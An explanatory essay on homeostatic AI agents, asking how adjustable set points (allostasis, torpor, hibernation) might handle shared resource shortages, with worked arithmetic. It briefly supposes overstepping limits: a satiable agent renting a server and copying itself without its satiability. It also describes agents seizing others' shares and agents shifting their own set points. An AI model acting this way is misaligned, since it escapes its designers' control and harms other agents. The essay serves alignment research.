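# Adjustable set points and allostasis as a response to scarcity in homeostatic AI agents

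## What is a homeostatic agent, and what goes wrong when there is not enough for all?

A homeostatic agent acts to keep some quantity near a chosen value, called a set point, instead of pushing it as high as possible. A thermostat is the simplest case. Animals also correct deviations in their body temperature, blood sugar and water, and physiologists have called this process homeostasis since Walter Cannon's work in the 1920s. Some AI safety researchers want to build artificial agents that work this way, so that an agent with enough energy, money or computing time stops acquiring more. But the amounts that count as enough for each agent may add up to more than is available. One proposed remedy, also taken from biology, is to let the set points fall when supply falls.

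### Set points, deficits and drives

A warehouse robot might try to keep its battery at 80 per cent. This is its set point, the value it acts to restore. If the battery is at 50 per cent, the robot has a deficit of 30 points. The deficit produces a drive, which is a motivation to charge. The robot's gain is how strongly it responds to a deviation of a given size. With the same deficit, a high-gain robot puts down its parcel and heads for the charger, while a low-gain robot finishes the shelf first.

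The consumption rate, which is how fast the robot uses charge, is separate from the set point. Suppose the robot uses 10 points an hour. Lowering its set point from 80 to 60 saves 20 points of charging once, but the robot still needs 10 points for every hour it works. Animals in torpor, a reversible and regulated fall in metabolism and body temperature, lower both their set point and their consumption rate, but a machine won't necessarily do the same.

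Most models make the drive grow faster than the deficit, usually by squaring the deficit. A deficit of 3 then produces a drive of 9, and a deficit of 10 produces a drive of 100. The squared deficit also serves as a loss, a number that the agent or its designer tries to make small. A robot 3 units over its set point has the same loss as one 3 units under.

The usual way to make such an agent learn comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In reinforcement learning an agent discovers by trial and error which actions bring reward, and normally a designer decides by hand what the reward is. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the agent's internal state instead. Reward is the reduction of drive: the drive before an outcome minus the drive after it. With a squared drive, an agent that has a deficit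 *d* and receives *k* units earns

reward = *d*² − (*d* − *k*)² = *k*(2*d* − *k*).

Suppose the set point is 10 and a portion is 2 units of food. For an agent at 4, eating the portion lowers its drive from 36 to 16 and earns a reward of 20. An agent at 8 earns only 4 from the same portion. An agent already at 10 overshoots the set point and is punished with a reward of −4. The same food is therefore worth more to a hungrier agent.

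Keramati and Gutkin's general formula raises each deviation to a power *n*, adds the results across all regulated quantities and takes the *m*-th root. The squared version is the case *n* = 2, *m* = 1. They favour exponents with *n* > *m* > 1, because then a severe need also lowers the value of satisfying other needs, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. The squared version lacks this coupling, but its arithmetic is easy.

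They also prove that an agent which maximizes this reward over time keeps its deviations over time as small as possible, provided it discounts the future, meaning it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without discounting, a long period of starvation would not reduce the agent's total reward as long as it ended up well fed, because it would regain during recovery all the reward it lost while starving. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews later work, including physical robots and simulated bodies that learn to move because they have to reach food.

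### The case for agents that can have enough

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have long worried about agents that maximize. The standard example is an AI that makes paperclips and has no reason to stop. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues for homeostatic agents instead in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. A homeostatic agent asked for 100 paperclips makes about 100 and then stops. If it has several such goals, and its loss is the weighted sum of their squared deviations, extreme effort on one goal soon stops reducing the total loss, because the others drift off target and their squared deviations grow. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction more readily, since it is already designed on the assumption that people may change its set points.

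One gap in the case, raised by a commenter on the post, is that a satiable agent could still build an insatiable one. It could rent a server, copy its own code without whatever made it satiable, and set the copy to guard the paperclips forever. Pihlakas granted that this could happen but disputed that the first agent would lose nothing by it. He replied that homeostasis is necessary for a safe agent but was never meant to be sufficient.

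A second, practical gap is that writing down a homeostatic reward does not by itself produce a homeostatic agent. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents a set of small grid worlds, one of which penalizes an agent for having too little or too much food. Simple handwritten rules scored 8.2 there, while an agent moving at random scored −90.8. Nine configurations of three standard learning algorithms, each trained for about a million steps, did no better than chance, scoring between −90.7 and −92.4. Neither did GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, in its single trial. Yet that model and one of the three algorithms came close to the best possible score when the task was to eat as much as they could. These systems are old and weak, so the results are little guide to current ones, but they do show that an agent should not be assumed to stop at its set point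 without testing.

Even if the training works and every agent stops at its set point, the set points can still add up to more than there is to share, a problem that better training cannot remove.

### Four agents and 28 units

Suppose four agents share a supply of 28 units a day. Their set points are 4, 8, 12 and 16 units a day, which add up to 40. The regulated quantity in this example is the day's intake itself, so a lower set point would mean a lower demand. This is a collective shortage, meaning that the agents' set points add up to more than the supply. However the 28 units are divided, the deficits will sum to at least 12.

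If harm is the total squared loss, the division that does the least harm makes all the deficits equal. When two agents have unequal deficits, say 4 and 2, moving a unit from the better-off agent to the worse-off one lowers their combined loss from 20 to 18, and such transfers keep lowering the loss until the deficits are equal. With twelve units missing among four agents, each agent is 3 short, and they receive 1, 5, 9 and 13.

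| How the 28 units are divided | Units received | Deficits | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal deficits | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 36 |
| Same percentage of each set point | 2.8, 5.6, 8.4, 11.2 | 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Equal shares, capped at the set point | 4, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 4, 8 | 80 |
| Smallest set points first | 4, 8, 12, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 144 |

The best division by this measure leaves every agent 3 units short of its set point every day. Apart from the percentage rule, it is the only division in the table that satisfies no agent. All the safety benefits described above depend on the agent reaching its set point, so an agent that is always short never rests, never becomes indifferent to further gains, and is never willing to let others have what is left. Below its set point, a homeostatic agent behaves much like a maximizer, because more is always better for it.

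Self-interested agents would not leave the least-loss division alone either. If one agent takes a unit from another, the taker's loss falls by 5, from 9 to 4, and the victim's rises by 7, from 9 to 16, so the group's total loss rises by 2. But an agent that attends only to its own drive has no reason to count the victim's loss, and all four agents have the same incentive to take every day.

Each homeostatic agent would stop after taking 3 extra units, whereas a maximizer would keep taking more. But those 3 units have to come from the other agents. If an agent takes one unit from each of the others, their deficits rise to 4, and the smallest agent is left with nothing.

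Equal deficits also do not mean equal hardship. The agent with a set point of 16 gets 81 per cent of it, and the agent with a set point of 4 gets 25 per cent. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the set points stand for, which the squared loss does not capture. If 4 units is a comfortable margin, a day on 1 unit may do no damage. If the agent cannot function on fewer than 2, the division with the least total loss shuts it down.

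### Objectives that cannot be met

Pihlakas saw a version of this problem inside a single agent. He writes that some homeostatic objectives may be impossible to achieve without sacrificing everything else, and that such an objective turns into a "negative utility monster". The phrase adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a creature that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that maximizing total happiness would mean giving it everything. An unattainable objective has the same effect because it always stays furthest from its target, so the agent gives it all its attention. Pihlakas concludes that the agent needs some sort of triage and must sometimes give up an objective.

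Because the loss squares each shortfall, one large shortfall can outweigh several small ones. Suppose an agent is 10 units short of energy and exactly on target for a second need. One more unit of energy cuts its loss from 100 to 81, a drop of 19, while letting the second need slip by 4 units adds only 16. So the agent will give up four units of the second need for one unit of energy, and it will still be 9 units short of energy. The pressure grows if the shortfall carries over. If an agent's store runs down by 3 units a day, its drive rises from 9 to 36 to 81 over three days.

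If reward is the reduction of drive, effort toward a strictly impossible objective earns no reward, and a competent learner should discover this and turn to something else. That seems right, but a scarce resource is rarely impossible to get. It just takes a lot of effort to get, often because another agent has it. Many designs also do not calculate what an effort will achieve. In the simulated animals of Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, the strength of each behaviour is the deficit multiplied by one plus the perceived availability of the resource, and the animal follows the strongest behaviour. An animal with an energy deficit of 0.5 and no food in sight will keep looking for food (0.5 × 1 = 0.5) and pass over a companion who could relieve a social deficit of 0.2 (0.2 × 2 = 0.4, if full availability counts as 1).

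Pihlakas lists as an open question how homeostatic agents that exist side by side can avoid interfering with each other's set points. One agent might change another's set point, which is the target itself, or it might leave the target alone and push the measured value away from it, for example by eating the food. The four agents above interfere in the second way. Pihlakas suggests that the answer most likely involves a hierarchy of authority, with audits that hold those higher up accountable for what their subordinates do. A hierarchy can settle which agent eats first, but it can't increase the supply from 28 units to the 40 that the agents need.

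Pihlakas's own test of sharing is milder. In one of his grid worlds, two agents share a single food tile that only one can use at a time, and an agent scores for cooperation whenever the other eats. The tile never runs out, so the agents only have to take turns. Taking turns would not make up the shortfall when there are only 28 units, because 12 would still be missing.

### Letting the set point fall

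When supply cannot be increased to meet the agents' set points, it may be possible to lower the set points instead. In about the simplest version of this idea, Khan gives his animals a baseline energy set point of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. When food is scarce and internal errors mount, the set point drops, but never below a floor of 0.5. When conditions settle, it drifts back towards 0.7. Allostasis is the general name for regulation that predicts demand and changes set points or behaviour in advance.

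In the four-agent example, each agent lowers its set point by 3, to 1, 5, 9 and 13, for a total of 28. Every deficit is now zero, so the agents can rest. No agent gains by taking from another, because an extra unit would be an overshoot and so a punishment. When the supply recovers, the set points rise back to 4, 8, 12 and 16.

The agents receive exactly as much food as they did under the least-loss division, but the drive is gone. This makes the proposal attractive, and it is also the best reason to be suspicious of it. If the original set points were higher than the agents needed, the agents have given up only slack, and with it a motive to fight. If the original set points marked what the agents needed to work properly, the damage continues and the drive no longer signals it.

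A floor limits how much an agent can give up. If the smallest agent has a floor of 2, it can give up only 2 units, and the other three must give up the remaining 10, or 3⅓ each. If the floors add up to more than the supply, no adjustment can remove the shortage, and at least one agent must get less than its floor.

The proposal also fits awkwardly with part of the case for homeostatic agents. Pihlakas wants an agent to accept new set points from people but not to bring such changes about itself. An adapting agent, one whose set point falls when supply falls, changes its own target. This may be harmless if designers fix the adjustment rule beforehand and the agent cannot influence what triggers it, but the second condition is hard to meet when there are other agents. The agent needs some signal that supply has fallen, and someone else may be able to fake that signal.

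Before recommending adjustable set points, we would therefore need to know whether animals actually lower their set points in hard times or only use less energy, and whether scarcity ever raises a set point. We would also need to decide how far each agent should lower its set point and what its minimum should be. The most important problem is that an agent that keeps its set point while the others lower theirs may take the resources they give up.

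## What does allostasis add to homeostasis?

The word *allostasis* comes from the study of disease. The neuroscientist Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer coined it in 1988 and defined it as stability through change. According to *Allostasis revisited* (2022), they had noticed that many human illnesses seemed to come from set points that had shifted to damaging levels, rather than from a simple failure of homeostasis. One example was high blood pressure, which a body may defend under long stress.

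### Blood pressure over a day

Each heartbeat produces a new blood pressure value, or 100,000 to 130,000 a day in a healthy person, according to Atlas of Science's *The enigma of blood pressure variation*. Pressure usually falls during sleep and rises around waking. If the body had a single fixed set point, most of these values would be errors it had yet to correct. Sterling argues that the brain predicts what pressure the body will need and adjusts it in advance. His *Predictive regulation and human design* describes how the brain does this through nerves, hormones and the appetite for salt, which work on different time scales.

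Sterling (2012) extended this explanation to regulation in general, arguing that the body's goal is survival and reproduction, not constancy. Feedback is inefficient because it corrects an error only after it occurs. Prediction makes errors smaller and rarer, and it lets organs share reserves instead of each keeping its own. An animal that moves somewhere cooler before it starts to sweat saves salt and water. The title of a later paper, Schulkin and Sterling (2019), calls allostasis a "brain-centered, predictive mode of physiological regulation".

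Allostasis also suggests a different way to treat high blood pressure. Doctors can prescribe drugs that remove salt and water or widen the blood vessels, but Sterling argues that these don't treat the cause, because the brain still predicts a need for high pressure. He would reduce the demands on the patient and increase the patient's sense of control, so that the brain predicts a need for lower pressure. Similarly, if an artificial agent's set point follows a forecast, a wrong forecast will make the set point wrong, however well the agent holds it.

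### Three claims in one word

In *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, Ramsay and Woods (2014) find three claims in the original idea of allostasis: correction can come before the error, set points move, and a central controller in the brain sets priorities among needs. An agent can have any one of these features without the other two.

Animals often correct for an error before it occurs. An animal that expects a meal releases insulin before it eats, which limits the later rise in blood sugar. If the meal never arrives, the insulin pushes blood sugar below target, so a wrong prediction can cause an error. Acting early doesn't require the set point to change. A robot that expects a queue at the charger later can recharge early while keeping its battery set point at 80 per cent.

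Fever is the standard example of a moving set point. Ramsay and Woods describe a test, due to the physiologist Christopher Gordon, that uses the body's response to distinguish fever from overheating when the temperature is the same. Someone whose temperature has reached 39 degrees in a hot room sweats and looks for somewhere cooler, because the room has forced their temperature above its set point. Someone whose temperature is climbing through 39 degrees because of an infection shivers and reaches for a blanket, because the set point has risen and their temperature is still below it.

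The same test works on the four agents that share 28 units. If an agent's set point was 12 units and it now receives 9, it may have lowered its set point to 9, or it may be getting less than its set point. If it still tries to get more, its set point has not fallen to 9.

Sterling thinks that the brain acts as a central controller and enforces trade-offs when needs conflict. For example, a dehydrated animal in the heat may stop sweating to save water and let its temperature rise. He sums up the rule as "from each organ according to its ability, to each organ according to its need". This rule is easier to follow inside a body than in a group of agents, because organs share one brain and live or die together, while four AI agents may have four owners and no common controller.

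Even a single agent may not need a controller to set its priorities. *Drive competition underlies effective allostatic orchestration* (2022) describes a simulated animal that needed both warmth and water but had no separate part to rank those needs. Each need excited its own group of model neurons, the two groups inhibited each other, and the stronger group steered the animal. In 50 runs, the warm area gradually shrank, and the animal kept changing its route to follow it.

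An agent can adapt to scarcity with only a moving set point. A rule that lowers the set point after food has become scarce, like the one in Khan's simulated animals, does not require prediction, and each agent can apply it alone. Prediction would give the agent more time to respond, but it would not necessarily make the agent frugal, because an agent that expects a shortage might equally well stock up.

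### What adapting costs

Lowering their set points to fit the supply did the four agents no harm, but an animal's organs and tissues wear down when its body has to adapt again and again. In 1993 Bruce McEwen and Eliot Stellar introduced the term *allostatic load* for this wear. Romero, Dickens and Cyr (2009), in *The reactive scope model*, compare it to paying for emergencies out of savings. One emergency does no lasting harm, but a series of them leaves less and less for the next. Some of the damage is reversible, such as the changes stress can make to the connections between neurons, but stress can also kill neurons, which is permanent.

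McEwen and Wingfield (2003), in *The concept of allostasis in biology and biomedicine*, turned load into an energy budget. In the notation of *Allostasis revisited*,

load = *E*e + *E*i + *E*o,

where *E*e is the energy an animal needs just to exist, *E*i is the cost of its daily routine, and *E*o is the extra cost of unpredictable events such as storms or injuries. The animal is in trouble when the load exceeds *E*g, the energy in the food available to it.

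Suppose a nesting bird uses 50 units of energy a day to stay alive and 30 on its routine, which includes feeding its chicks. It can find 100 units of food, so it has 20 to spare. Then a storm raises its energy needs by 30 units, and the load rises to 110, which is more than the food can supply. McEwen and Wingfield call this Type 1 allostatic overload. It sends the animal into an emergency life-history stage, in which it drops activities such as breeding or migration and does only what helps it survive. If the bird abandons its nest and cuts the energy it uses on its routine from 30 units to 15, the load falls to 95, and the bird can wait for the storm to pass and then resume its normal life.

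Type 2 overload occurs when energy is plentiful but social conflict keeps the load high. It does not trigger an emergency stage. McEwen and Wingfield say it occurs in human society and among some captive animals, and that only learning and changes in the social structure can relieve it. So agents may keep harming each other even when supply is adequate.

Type 1 overload is the closest biological counterpart of collective shortage, since demand exceeds supply in both. But the bird balances only its own budget, whereas in a collective shortage, whether an agent is in overload depends on how much the others take.

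The bird also saves energy by doing less, in addition to lowering its set point. This partly answers the worry that lower set points only hide a shortage. To copy the emergency stage fully, a designer would give each agent a list of tasks to drop when supply falls and lower its set point to match the smaller workload.

The energy budget depends on the period over which it is measured, which is one of the weaknesses a designer would inherit. A sleeping bird uses more energy overnight than it takes in, but this is not an emergency. An agent would likewise need to average its supply over a sensible period before reacting.

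Romero and colleagues object that the same energy shortfall can do different amounts of damage. A starving animal first burns mostly fat and later breaks down proteins it needs to live, which is far more harmful. They add that starving animals become lethargic and lower their metabolic rate, and that the model has no mechanism to predict this. McEwen and Wingfield also expected stress hormones to rise and fall with the load, but *Allostasis revisited* reports that tests in birds tentatively rejected this. The energy budget seems a reasonable guide to when an animal must cut back, but a poor guide to how much harm the shortage does.

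### Was any of this new?

Some physiologists think allostasis only renames what they already knew, and the disagreement continues. Bettinger and Friston (2023) argue in *Conceptual Foundations of Physiological Regulation incorporating the Free Energy Principle* that many of the supposedly new elements were integral to the original descriptions of homeostasis. But *Bridging physiology and psychology*, a 2026 paper on teaching, presents the move from reactive homeostasis to predictive allostasis as a major advance.

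The critics are right that homeostasis did not originally mean strict constancy. Walter Cannon wrote in 1932 that the word "does not imply something set and immobile", and he chose a Greek root meaning "similar" rather than "same". The idea that homeostasis has a fixed set point comes more from control theory, which physiologists adopted from engineers after the Second World War, than from Cannon.

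The critics have a weaker case on anticipation. Ramsay and Woods find neither learning nor anticipation in Cannon's account of homeostasis, although Cannon knew from Pavlov's work that the brain can start digestive secretions before any food arrives. Later physiologists filled this gap, and Martin Moore-Ede was already writing about "predictive homeostasis" in 1986. Sterling answers that prediction cannot be merely added to feedback, because feedback is too inefficient to be the main mechanism. That may be true of bodies, but it does not show that prediction requires a moving set point.

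A designer can therefore add prediction without changing the set points. Keramati and Gutkin's agent does best by keeping its deviations from the set points small over time, so it benefits from preventing a deficit it has learned to foresee.

In 1990, two years after Sterling and Eyer introduced the term *allostasis*, Nicholas Mrosovsky used *rheostasis* for a change in the set point, the level that an animal defends. The idea is older than both terms. Harold Hammel and his colleagues put an adjustable set point into a model of temperature regulation in 1963.

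Defenders of the term allostasis reply that it covers more than the movement of a set point. McEwen wanted to reserve homeostasis for the quantities that an animal must maintain to survive, such as the oxygen and acidity of its blood, and to use allostasis for the changes that protect them. This division is useful, though it does not entirely fit animals in torpor, which let their body temperature fall. Rheostasis is a more exact word for an agent that lowers its set point in a shortage, because it means only that the defended level has moved, whether or not the brain predicted the need or the change did any good.

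This dispute leaves a designer to decide which set points may change and what signal should change them. Many animals time seasonal changes by day length, which rivals cannot alter. The amount of food in view is a more direct sign of scarcity, but rivals can reduce it by eating.

### Does the body have a set point at all?

Ramsay and Woods go further and doubt that the body contains set points in the engineer's sense. A thermostat stores a target temperature and compares it with the current one. Physiologists have looked for a similar central target for body temperature, and many now think there isn't one. In an experiment on pigs published in 1973, Carlisle and Ingram worked with the spinal cord and the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, warming one while cooling the other. The pigs produced warming and cooling responses at the same time, which a single controller should have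 prevented.

On the newer view, the body has many separate loops, each with its own sensor and its own threshold for acting. Body temperature settles where their combined effects balance, at a level Ramsay and Woods call a balance point. Suppose an agent keeps a store of food and uses half of it every day. It searches for 12 hours a day, minus one hour for each unit in store, and finds one unit an hour. With 8 units in store, it searches for 4 hours, finds 4 units and uses 4, so the store stays at 8. An observer would say that the agent has a set point of 8, but that number does not appear in its rules. The number 12 does, but it is the level at which the agent would stop searching, and the store never reaches it.

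Now suppose food becomes scarcer and an hour's search finds half a unit. The store settles at 6 units, where the agent searches for 6 hours, finds 3 units and uses 3. It searches 50% longer than before, even though living on a smaller store makes it seem to have adapted. Several such agents would compete harder for food. To make the agent search less, a designer would have to lower the 12. If it were 9, the agent would settle at 4.5 units and search for 4.5 hours.

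So an animal that is thin in a hard winter may not have lowered its set point. It may just have reached a new balance, with as much drive to eat as before, or more.

A variable's level can be a misleading guide to its set point, as armadillos show. At −5 °C they shiver so much that their body temperature rises up to 3 degrees above normal, and in one experiment it stayed high through three hours of cold. A thermostat with a fixed set point would have switched the heating off. The armadillos' set point might have risen, but Ramsay and Woods think it more likely that cold sensors near the skin keep driving heat production, whatever the temperature inside. They propose to keep the word allostasis for disorderly regulation of this kind, in which responses overshoot, persist after their cause has gone, or work against each other. Sterling uses the same word for the body's most efficient form of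 regulation, so readers learn little from a claim that an AI agent is "allostatic" until its author defines the term.

The physiologist Kazuyuki Kanosue and his colleagues, who built a model of temperature control without a set point, note that both a fever and a hot room can raise the balance point. A rise alone therefore does not show what the body is trying to do. Gordon's test can still tell a fever from the effect of a hot room, and Ramsay and Woods accept that a body can behave as if it had a set point. The term can therefore still describe the body's behaviour, even if no nerve cell stores a set point.

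Biological set points did not have to evolve in a readable form, but a designer can make an agent's set point an explicit variable, so that people can inspect it, set a minimum for it and record each change. This also suits Pihlakas's hope that homeostatic agents will accept new set points from people. But an explicit variable gives an attacker a single number to change. If the level comes only from the balance of many loops, there is no such number for an attacker to change, or for people to inspect and keep above a minimum.

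The rule that adjusts a set point needs to be designed as carefully as the set point itself. In George Koob and Michel Le Moal's model of addiction, each dose of a drug provokes a reaction in the brain that overshoots and leaves the person feeling worse than before. Another dose brings brief relief but makes the next overshoot larger. By taking the drug, the person keeps shifting their set point for mood, which encourages them to take more. An agent whose actions can influence its own set point could get into a similar spiral.

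An agent may also fail to obey an explicit variable, as the failures in Pihlakas's grid worlds showed. Training can leave an agent with thresholds that nobody wrote down. A designer who lowers the variable from 12 to 9 still has to give the agent 9 units and see whether it tries to get more.

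## How do animals lower their needs when food runs short?

Many small mammals respond to hunger by letting their bodies cool for a few hours, which is called daily torpor. A mouse has about 14 times as much surface area for its volume as a person, so it loses heat fast. In a room at 22 °C, it uses up to 30 per cent of its energy to keep warm, and it has so little space for fat that even a short fast can be disastrous. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap (2026), in *Hot take on a cool topic*, say that daily torpor can cut a mouse's metabolic rate by 75 to 80 per cent.

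Torpor is the obvious biological model for an agent that lowers its needs when resources are scarce, but it is inexact because the animal lowers its target for body temperature rather than for stored energy. A mouse short of food tolerates being cold so that its energy store lasts longer. A warehouse robot would do the equivalent by working more slowly to save its battery, which is different from lowering its target charge.

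### Into torpor and out again

A mouse enters torpor when it spends more energy than it can get. Ambler, Hitrec and Pickering (2022), in *Turn it off and on again*, list several ways to induce torpor in a laboratory: removing food, cutting the ration, cooling the room during a fast, or making the mouse work harder for each meal. The last method works even though the mouse can still earn food, which suggests that it responds to its whole energy budget and not just to an empty stomach or a cold room. Body fat, a recent meal or even an expected meal can prevent torpor. Torpor also seems to be a last resort, because fasting mice that can choose between a cool place and a warm one choose the warm one and avoid torpor.

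In *Hypometabolism during Daily Torpor in Mice*, Sunagawa and Takahashi (2016) took food away from mice for 24 hours while holding the room at a fixed temperature. Torpor typically began in the second half of the day. Every mouse entered torpor at 12 °C or warmer, but only about half did at 8 °C.

The mouse controls its own cooling. Its heart slows and its oxygen use falls before its temperature does, and it cools more slowly than a mouse that researchers chill with a drug or cold. Its heart rate falls from about 600 beats a minute to about 150. Blood pressure drops by only 25 to 30 per cent, because the blood vessels tighten as the heart slows. Many mice also cool briefly or slightly a few times before the main descent.

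There is a limit to how cold the mouse will get. In Sunagawa and Takahashi's experiment, the body temperature of torpid mice fell with room temperature, reaching an average of 27.4 °C in a room at 12 °C. In a room at 8 °C, the mice stayed at 27.6 °C, about a degree warmer than that trend predicted. They also used more oxygen than predicted, which suggests they were producing extra heat. One degree in six mice is modest evidence for a minimum body temperature, but other experiments also support one. Ambler and colleagues report in their 2022 review that torpid mice usually stay about two degrees warmer than their surroundings and defend a minimum of 16 to 19 °C. It is unclear why the minimum differs so much between experiments, though Sunagawa and Takahashi suspect genetic differences between the mice.

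When the food comes back, so does the mouse. It can rewarm in less than an hour, using its own heat.

### Set point or gain?

A mouse may cool because its set point has fallen or because its heating has become sluggish. To tell the two apart, Sunagawa and Takahashi fitted their measurements to a simple model of a mouse at rest:

heat produced = *H* × (set point − body temperature)

heat lost = *G* × (body temperature − temperature of the surroundings)

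*H* is the gain, the extra heat the mouse makes for each degree it is below its set point. *G* is the heat-loss coefficient, the heat that escapes for each degree by which the mouse is warmer than its surroundings. When body temperature is steady the two amounts are equal, and a little algebra gives

heat produced = *HG* ÷ (*H* + *G*) × (set point − temperature of the surroundings).

In torpid mice, the gain fell by 91.5 per cent, while the set point fell by only 3.79 °C. The heat-loss coefficient fell by 37 per cent, perhaps partly because their posture in torpor exposes less of their surface.

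We can use the model to calculate how much each change saves. Suppose an animal has a set point of 38 °C, a gain of 10 and a heat-loss coefficient of 1, and its surroundings are at 20 °C. These are round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. In Sunagawa and Takahashi's mice, the gain was about 23 times the heat-loss coefficient before torpor and 3 times during it. The table applies the drops they measured in the set point and the gain, and keeps the heat-loss coefficient at 1.

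| What the animal lowers | Set point (°C) | Gain | Body temperature (°C) | Deficit (°C) | Heat produced | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38 | 10 | 36.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | none |
| Set point only | 34.2 | 10 | 32.9 | 1.3 | 12.9 | 21% |
| Gain only | 38 | 0.85 | 28.3 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 49% |
| Both | 34.2 | 0.85 | 26.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 60% |

Lowering the gain saves more than twice as much energy as lowering the set point. If the heat-loss coefficient also falls by 37 per cent, the saving rises to 69 per cent and the body is nearly two degrees warmer, at 28.2 °C. Of these changes, only better insulation saves energy without making the animal colder.

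An animal that has only lowered its set point is as close to its target as before, but an animal in mouse-like torpor is 7.7 degrees short of its target, almost five times as far as when it was active, and does little about it. If its drive were the squared deficit, as in most models of homeostatic agents, the drive would have risen from about 3 to 59 while the animal's efforts fell by more than half. A model that turns drive directly into effort therefore cannot reproduce torpor unless it adds a separate gain that can change.

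Agents that share a supply also behave differently under the two adjustments. An agent that has lowered its set point from 12 units to 9 will leave a tenth unit for the others. An agent that has lowered its gain instead stops struggling for more, but at 9 units it is still 3 short of its set point and would be better off with any extra unit. Its level also depends more on its surroundings, as it did in the mice, whose body temperature changed by 0.04 degrees for each degree of change in the room when they were active and by 0.26 degrees when they were torpid.

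Sunagawa and Takahashi estimated the set point from their data rather than finding it in the brain. It is the temperature at which heat production would reach zero if the straight line through the data continued that far. They use the term for whatever temperature the body's mechanisms jointly drive towards, which avoids the dispute about whether the body stores a target. The estimates are also imprecise, with a plausible range of 30.9 to 34.7 °C for the torpid set point. But the ranges for the gain before and during torpor are far apart, so the main finding looks solid for these mice, which were all young males of one strain.

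Researchers have suggested three reasons why a mouse might leave its set point nearly unchanged. First, adjusting only the gain is simpler and more stable than adjusting both. Second, a high set point keeps the tissues from getting colder than they can tolerate. Third, the set point may change too slowly for a mouse that must be active again within an hour, since in hibernators it falls more slowly than the gain. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, but the third is the most interesting for a designer because it suggests adjusting the gain in short emergencies and the set point in long ones.

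### Hibernators lower both

Animals that hibernate for months move their set points a long way. Sunagawa and Takahashi compare their mice with two hibernators from earlier studies.

| Animal | Set point when active (°C) | Set point in torpor (°C) | Fall in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| House mouse | 36.1–37.2 | 30.9–34.7 | 91.5% |
| Yellow-bellied marmot | 36.3–37.0 | 6.2–9.5 | nearly 90% |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 37.2–37.9 | 1.2–12.5 | more than 90% |

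The gain falls by about the same proportion in all three, so the difference between them comes from the set point. If the animal from the worked example were in a burrow at 5 °C, cutting its gain by 90 per cent would save 45 per cent of its heat. Lowering its set point from 38 to 8 °C would save 91 per cent, and doing both would save 95 per cent. Lowering the gain therefore does not always save more than lowering the set point. It did in the mouse example only because the set point there changed so little.

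Daily torpor and hibernation also have different triggers. According to Ambler and colleagues' 2022 review, a shortage of calories triggers daily torpor, which lasts six or seven hours on average in a 30-gram animal. In species that must hibernate, the season is the trigger, so they prepare for a yearly shortage before it arrives. They eat more than they need, then spend more than 120 hours at a time in torpor, with oxygen use as low as 6 per cent of the basal rate, the rate of an animal at complete rest.

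An animal can avoid an internal shortage when supply is low if its demand falls too. Hibernating arctic ground squirrels breathe very little, and their hearts pump very little blood. Yet their blood lactate, which rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is the same as in active squirrels.

### A few organs make most of the saving

Ambler, Pickering and Swoap argue that a mouse can enter torpor without the body-wide signal to slow metabolism that physiologists have long assumed it needs. The mouse first falls asleep, so it stops using energy to move about. Its brain then reduces the activity of brown fat, a tissue that burns fuel to make heat, and they estimate that this saves 25 to 60 per cent of an active mouse's metabolic rate. The heart slows further than it does in sleep, which saves about another 10 per cent. Slower breathing and an empty gut save a little more.

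The fall in body temperature then saves more energy. Chemical reactions in the body slow by about 8 per cent for each degree of cooling, so cooling from 36 to 25 °C cuts a mouse's remaining metabolic rate by about 60 per cent. If the early changes have already halved the rate, which is roughly what Ambler, Pickering and Swoap estimate, the mouse is left with 20 per cent of its original rate. That fits the measured saving of 75 to 80 per cent.

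Their best evidence comes from experiments that triggered torpor in mice by activating nerve cells in the brain. At 20 °C, the mice's oxygen use fell by about 75 per cent. At 32 °C, where a mouse needs no extra heat, oxygen use barely changed. If the signal had slowed metabolism directly in every cell, oxygen use should have fallen at 32 °C too.

Two findings suggest that some animals also suppress their metabolism directly. Ambler and colleagues noted in 2022 that mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, work more slowly when taken from torpid mice, even at 37 °C. And black bears cut their oxygen use by about 75 per cent while cooling only to around 33 °C, which by itself should save them 27 per cent. Ambler, Pickering and Swoap accept that large hibernators probably do suppress their metabolism directly. They argue from existing data and estimate several of the components,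 but their account seems the simpler one for mice. It also fits the finding about gain, since a lower gain could take the form of brown fat that barely responds to cold.

### Short rations and missing stores

Most food shortages are partial, and mice respond more strongly to more severe ones. In *The effects of graded levels of calorie restriction*, Mitchell, Delville and colleagues (2015) gave groups of male mice 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent less food than normal for 12 weeks. Once the mice had settled, their average body temperature fell roughly linearly with the severity of the restriction. Later, some mice, mostly those on the harsher diets, also began to have bouts of torpor.

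The mice took weeks to adjust. They got warmer on the first day of restriction, but then their temperature fell, reaching its lowest point after about 19 days in the group with the mildest restriction and 35 days in the group with the harshest. Three of the eight mice on the mildest diet showed no fall. Temperature did not respond in other mice that got less protein but the same number of calories, so the signal seems to be specific to energy. Levels of leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases, and of the growth-promoting hormone IGF-1 together accounted for 60 per cent of the variation in temperature near the end. Daily averages cannot show whether the set point or the gain had changed, or whether the mice were just less active.

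How far an animal lowers its needs can depend on how much food it has stored. Siutz and Millesi (2017), in *Torpor patterns in common hamsters with and without access to food stores*, kept female hamsters at 6 °C through the winter. One group could hoard two kilograms of pellets. The other received 20 grams a day, and the researchers removed any leftovers the next morning. Deep torpor occurred in 4 of the 9 hamsters with stores and 11 of the 12 without. That difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the hamsters without stores also reached clearly lower body temperatures in torpor and were slightly cooler when awake.

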